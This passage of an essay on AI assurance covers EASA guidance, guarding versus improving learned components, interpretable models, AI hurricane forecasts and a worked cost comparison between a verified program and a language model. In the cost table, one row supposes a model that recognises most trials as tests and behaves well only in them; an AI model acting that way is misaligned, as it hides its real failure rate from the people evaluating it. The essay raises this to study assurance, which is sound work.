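The agency's non-binding guidance is further ahead. In June 2026, EASA released a third version of its concept paper on AI, open for comment until 12 August, which adds level 3, reinforcement learning and systems that reason from explicit rules. A blog post about its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the paper explicitly covers language models. Developers could use off-the-shelf models, subject to strict limits on how critical the function is. Artificial general intelligence remains excluded because nobody can currently certify it. The paper also proposes letting a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall qualify at an assurance level one step lower than normal, unless a failure would be catastrophic. The required level would then depend on the system's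 overall safety benefit as well as the danger of a failure.

None of this is binding yet. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to write the general framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was still moving towards such requirements in September. EASA's conference paper that month did not list the second proposal among recent publications.

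### Ranking whole systems

The official schemes all cover a model's use as well as the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, go further and propose assessing the whole deployed system. They arrange systems by the ratio of conventional engineering to AI. The range starts with self-driving cars in which AI handles only perception, followed by systems built for one purpose that AI makes possible, such as logistics, and then systems that are little more than a wrapper around a language model. It ends with general models that are given a few instructions and can act on a computer, for which correctness is hard even to specify.

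This order explains more than a ranking by model alone, because the same language model can appear at several points along it. A larger share of conventional engineering usually means more places to put a check. But the share of AI in a system predicts what anyone can prove about it no better than the kind of model does. For example, the 20-prompt menu is almost entirely AI, yet it is easy to verify completely. A car may be mostly conventional engineering and still depend on a network to recognise pedestrians.

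## Whether to choose the more verifiable system

Suppose two systems can do the same job, and people can prove more about one of them. The argument for choosing that one has four steps:

1. For some jobs, developers must rule out grave failures before anyone uses the system.
2. Testing cannot rule them out.
3. Proof can.
4. So for those jobs, people should choose a system that admits proof.

The argument isn't meant for every job. A service that recommends films can learn from its mistakes, but someone may lose a hand the first time a system that stops a factory press makes a mistake.

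Whether testing is enough depends on how rare failures have to be. Bloomfield and Rushby describe assurance as weak if it supports a failure rate of about one in a thousand, modest at one in a million and strong at one in a billion. They suggest that risks to humanity's existence might call for one in a trillion. Testing alone can't establish the strong level that a flight control system needs, because of the 3/N bound, but it is enough for many office tasks.

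### Guarding a learned part or improving it

Bloomfield and Rushby defend what they call the *dependability* perspective, in which engineers trust learned parts as little as possible and surround them with simpler guards. Some of these guards are conventional programs backed by strong evidence. Engineers have long used similar methods to include off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

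Bloomfield and Rushby call the opposing view the *trustworthiness* perspective. Developers who take it try to make the learned part itself safe enough to rely on, through careful training, fine-tuning, built-in guardrails and automated examination. Bloomfield and Rushby object that people who take this approach often fail to assess realistically what harm the system could do and how confident anyone needs to be that it won't.

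In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same contrast as "safe use of AI" against "safe AI". They consider aligning opaque models intractable, and want policy makers to require or reward external monitoring, separation between components and designs that fail safely. They trust traditional software because engineers know exactly how it works. That is true of a small kernel like seL4, but much less so of a bank's forty-year-old accounts program.

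They accept that most real systems need both approaches, since a guard may itself depend on learned perception. The case for improving the model is strongest where nobody can build a good guard, as with a chatbot that gives medical advice.

Their position is also milder than step 4 of the argument, because it lets an unverified model handle most of the task as long as a verified part can prevent the worst outcomes.

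### Rudin's case for simpler models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people often give up nothing by choosing a model they can understand. She calls a model a *black box* if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or is a trade secret. An *interpretable* model has a restricted form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules. A model that people can read is usually easy to check.

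Her main example is predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. Many US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs, to help decide on bail and parole. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules instead:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
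- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County in Florida, the rules and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false predictions. CORELS finds such rules by minimising

(share of training cases predicted wrongly) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

Anyone can check these rules by reading them. As one would expect, more prior offences never change the prediction from arrest to no arrest. But for a woman with two prior offences, the prediction changes from no arrest at 20 to arrest at 21. Officials can see this oddity and decide whether to accept it. Outsiders can't look for similar oddities in COMPAS because its formula is secret. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it, so the obstacle here is commercial.

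Long lists of inputs also lead to more clerical errors. If people enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, 73% of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one error.

Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability don't generally conflict when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age and number of arrests. In her work on predicting electrical failures in New York City, different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data. Understanding the results helped her team more than changing the algorithm, because it exposed errors in the data that they could then fix.

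She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She acknowledges that interpretable models can take more computing and expert time to build, and that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from taking part.

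Both versions are reasonable for bail decisions and perhaps credit scores. They don't help much with general language models, because no short list of rules can do a chatbot's job. The stronger version also doesn't apply to the harder choice, when the black box performs better.

### When the verifiable system performs worse

Keeping a better system out of use can also lead to deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, the former head of Volkswagen, who said that Germany has roughly 3,200 traffic deaths a year and that even 320 due to driverless cars would be a disaster. He may be right about how the public would react. But if driverless cars replaced every human driver and caused 320 deaths a year, 2,880 fewer people would die each year. A rule that kept such cars off the road until someone proved them safe would delay that reduction.

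Supporters of proof can reply that nobody knows in advance that the number will be 320. It could be 32,000, and they want evidence first in order to find out before people die. Human drivers also mostly make mistakes separately, whereas a faulty update could affect every car of one make at once.

This reply justifies asking for strong evidence about the new system, but a fair comparison must still include the old system's expected harm as well as the new one's.

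### Whether the proof covers what matters

People may prove the properties that are easy to prove instead of the ones that matter. For example, a program proven never to crash can still calculate the wrong dose of a drug.

Even a proof that software meets all its requirements can miss a fatal flaw. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down because of wrong readings from a single sensor on each plane. The software largely did what its requirements specified. Bloomfield and Rushby include the MCAS crashes among disasters caused partly or wholly by unexpected interactions between components. Such interactions can occur even when each component works correctly.

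Defenders of proof have a good answer, which is that engineers can start from the dangers. In the process Bloomfield and Rushby describe, engineers first list what could go wrong and derive requirements from that list. They then verify that the specification meets the requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that anything else in the code does no unacceptable harm. The list may be incomplete, as it was for MCAS, but the engineers at least choose what to prove by how much harm it prevents.

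The worst outcome is sometimes the easiest to specify. Nobody has a formula for the right dose of a painkiller for every patient, but checking that a pump never gives more than 5 milligrams in any hour takes only simple arithmetic. Engineers can prove that the pump's software enforces this limit, whatever system chooses the dose. The proof doesn't show that a patient will get enough painkiller, and a doctor still has to set the limit correctly.

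A buyer should therefore ask which of the listed dangers a proof rules out. The number of proved properties tells them very little.

### Trust without understanding

A long record of success can justify relying on something that nobody understands. Doctors used aspirin to treat pain for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood since 1949, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

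*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes an argument that builds on such cases. Doctors know little about many of the causes they deal with, so they routinely make decisions that nobody can fully explain. Careful trials are often more reliable than the theories behind a treatment. For decades, surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a plausible theory about how the disease spreads, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well.

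If opaque decisions are normal in medicine, the opacity of a learned model is a weak reason to reject it. Some authors have suggested that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy may be a "lethal prejudice". But an accurate system helps patients only if doctors use it. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that this gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one.

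A well-known case offers reasons both for and against choosing the more verifiable system. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes an earlier project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate. But readable rules learned from the same data rated patients with asthma as lower risk, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. The researchers feared that the network had learned the same pattern and chose a simpler model for use with patients.

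The network's predictions were right for patients who got the usual care, but using them to decide who should get that care would have been dangerous. People noticed the danger only because they could read the rules. Caruana and colleagues later built an interpretable model for pneumonia that was about as accurate as the best black boxes they tried, as Rudin would expect.

The comparison with drugs has a weakness, as the review of explainability also reports. Doctors often expect a drug to work about as well outside its trial as it did inside, but a learned model can do much worse in another hospital in the same city. A record of past performance supports trust only while conditions resemble those in which it was collected. Building that record also requires someone to find out how each case ended, and the failures along the way have to be bearable.

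### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting nearly meets these conditions, because forecasters can score every forecast within days. Traditional models are mostly conventional programs that solve equations for the movement of air and heat. Engineers can read them, and could in principle prove that a routine solves its equation to a stated accuracy. Google DeepMind's model learned from past weather data, and nobody can read its parameters in the same way.

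Forecasters have to judge both physics-based and learned weather models by how accurate their past forecasts were. The physics-based models are usually ranked as more verifiable, but no proof about either kind could establish that a storm will turn north on Thursday, because nobody can measure the whole atmosphere precisely enough.

Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center write the official forecasts after comparing many models. The Miami station Local 10 reported in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that, up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. The station had earlier reported in *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) that AI models also beat the official path forecasts at nearly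 every range in 2025.

The National Weather Service, which includes the NHC, tells the public that the official forecast is more skilful and more consistent than any single model. The claim about skill doesn't fit the path scores for these two seasons, but the one about consistency has more support. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's forecasts jumped about at first, while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the scores, thought the official forecast had found the right track sooner, although DeepMind's errors were substantially smaller overall. The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, because officials can't order and cancel an evacuation every six hours.

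Hurricane Isaias, which struck Destin, Florida, on Friday, October 9, showed the danger of relying on a less accurate model. Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models had at first forecast a path towards southeastern Louisiana. According to Lowry (2026) in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, the main European and American physics-based systems predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours late. Their path errors were more than double the five-year average. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. A family in Destin who trusted the physics-based systems might have planned to leave on Friday, expecting the storm to arrive on Saturday.

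A larger comparison, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion about storms' paths. It tested learned models against the leading European physics-based system, which runs many forecasts from slightly different starting points. For about 90% of 41 cyclones from 2025, DeepMind's FGN model gave a higher probability than the physics-based system to the path the storm actually took. But the learned models tended to underestimate peak winds, and the physics-based system's estimates were closer. A city mainly concerned with whether its roofs will hold might reasonably weigh the models differently from one deciding whether to evacuate.

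A good average can also hide bad results in rare cases. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model. For storms from 2020 to 2024, the model predicted paths better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

Newer models seem to handle many extremes better. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that learned models which forecast a range of outcomes predicted record-breaking heat better than the European system, in every region and at every lead time they examined. They attribute many earlier bad results to comparisons between single forecasts with different aims. For example, a model trained to keep its average error small tends to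 predict values near the middle of the possible outcomes, which are rarely records. *Beyond the record* (2026) also reports that models which forecast a range of outcomes do better on most of the variables and lead times examined, even beyond local historical records. These results weaken the objection that learned models can't predict anything they haven't seen, but success with heat waves may not carry over to typhoons that turn suddenly.

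Regular scoring exposes some faults quickly. In 2025 the European centre's AI model predicted storms' strength less accurately than a forecast based on historical averages would have. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction for the model's single forecasts, which cut the error to a third when they tested it on storms from 2025.

The worst storms are still too few for strong statistical conclusions. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports one Atlantic hurricane in 2026, and Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026) reports ten in the eastern Pacific. If a model handled all 11 without a dangerous miss, the 3/N bound would show only that it dangerously misses fewer than about 27% of hurricanes. Dozens of forecasts for the same storm don't count as dozens of independent tests.

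The NHC doesn't have to choose a single model. Dan Brown, its head of operations, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, so specialists decide which ones to believe and how to blend them. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the NHC added DeepMind's model to some of its standard blends in 2026. The best forecasts of storm strength in the season up to early September also came from a blend, which corrects for the biases of its component models.

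Nobody can verify the learned model, but refusing to use it for this job on those grounds would be a mistake. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system is different. Operators hope never to need it, so it can't build up a record in real emergencies.

### A decision with numbers

Suppose an office can process applications with either a conventional program or a language model. The program makes an ordinary mistake in 2% of cases, and engineers have proved that it never makes a catastrophic one. The language model makes an ordinary mistake in 0.5% of cases. It made no catastrophic mistakes in 10,000 trials, so we can be 95% confident that it makes them in fewer than 0.03% of cases.

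Let an ordinary mistake cost 1 and a catastrophe cost C. The program then costs 0.02 per case on average. If the model's catastrophe rate is at the upper limit, the model costs

0.005 + 0.0003C.

This is less than 0.02 only if C is below 50. Over a million cases, the model would avoid 15,000 ordinary mistakes and could cause up to 300 catastrophes, or one for every 50 mistakes avoided.

If an ordinary mistake costs $5 in staff time and the worst possible mistake, a missed deadline, costs $200, C is 40 and the office should choose the model even on this cautious estimate. If an ordinary mistake costs $20 and a catastrophe costs $10 million, C is 500,000, and the model would need 100 million clean trials before the office should choose it by the same calculation.

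In general, the break-even value of C is the difference between the two rates of ordinary mistakes, divided by the model's catastrophe rate. Each row below changes one thing about the original example.

| Change | Catastrophe rate used | Model is better if C is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0003 | 50 |
| Only 1,000 clean trials | 0.003 | 5 |
| A million clean trials | 0.000003 | 5,000 |
| The judge misses half of all catastrophes | 0.0006 | 25 |
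| The model recognises 90% of trials as tests and behaves well in them | 0.003 | 5 |
| Programmers cut the program's mistakes to 1% | 0.0003 | 17 |
| The office uses an average estimate instead of the upper limit | 0.0001 | 150 |

The last row matters because the upper limit is deliberately pessimistic. Someone who wants the lowest average cost should average over all plausible catastrophe rates. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before the trials, the average after N trials without a catastrophe is 1/(N + 2), or about 0.0001 here. A different starting assumption would give a different average, and 10,000 trials can't show which assumption is right.

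The program's catastrophe rate of zero isn't certain either, since it depends on the proof's trusted base. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the specification omits a catastrophe that happens in one case in a thousand. This adds 0.00001 to the program's expected catastrophe rate, which is small next to the model's upper limit of 0.0003. But after a million clean trials, the model's upper limit would be 0.000003, and the model would be ahead on catastrophes as well as ordinary mistakes. To keep its advantage, the program would need thorough testing too.

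Using both systems can be better than choosing one. Suppose a verified monitor recognises every case in which the model could cause a catastrophe and sends it to the program instead. If the monitor diverts 10% of cases, and these are no harder than the rest, the rate of ordinary mistakes is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.65%.

This arrangement produces no catastrophes, so it beats the program alone no matter how large C is. But for many tasks, nobody knows how to build such a monitor.

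The calculation is unsuitable when attackers choose the inputs, because ordinary trials don't give an upper bound on how often attackers would cause a catastrophe. Average cost is also the wrong measure if the first catastrophe would bankrupt the company, because the company wouldn't survive to benefit from the later savings.

### What official guidance tells buyers

Recent official guidance seldom tells buyers to choose a system because it is more verifiable. The sixth principle in the Government Digital Service's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) is "You use the right tool for the job". The accompanying announcement, *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025), promises advice on how to tell whether AI is the right tool and how to buy it. *The People Factor*, a companion guide from the UK Government for people who buy or build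 generative AI tools, assumes that they have already compared such a tool with the alternatives and found it a good solution.

Guidance for critical infrastructure distinguishes more clearly between techniques. On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators. The guidance concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents because these raise more complex safety and security questions, but operators may also apply it to traditional statistical models and logic-based automation.

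Marcus Fowler, who runs the security company Darktrace Federal, told SC Media that the agencies encourage caution about relying primarily on language models for safety decisions, because the models are unpredictable and hard to explain. His reading of their advice is close to step 4 of the argument for proof, but limited to safety decisions.

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, chose not to recommend how the military should use AI in its software. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (National Academies, 2025) explains that the technology is changing too fast for specific advice and that the committee expects its general advice to hold whatever happens. That general advice includes using automatically verified evidence, where possible, instead of documents that people have checked by hand.

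The committee holds that assurance practices for human-written software also apply to software that contains AI. A supplier of a large network would therefore face the same demand for evidence as a supplier of a conventional program, and would usually find it harder to meet. The committee recommends further study of the risks and benefits.

Aviation has come closest to a binding preference, with the ceiling on learned components in the draft standard from SAE and EUROCAE.
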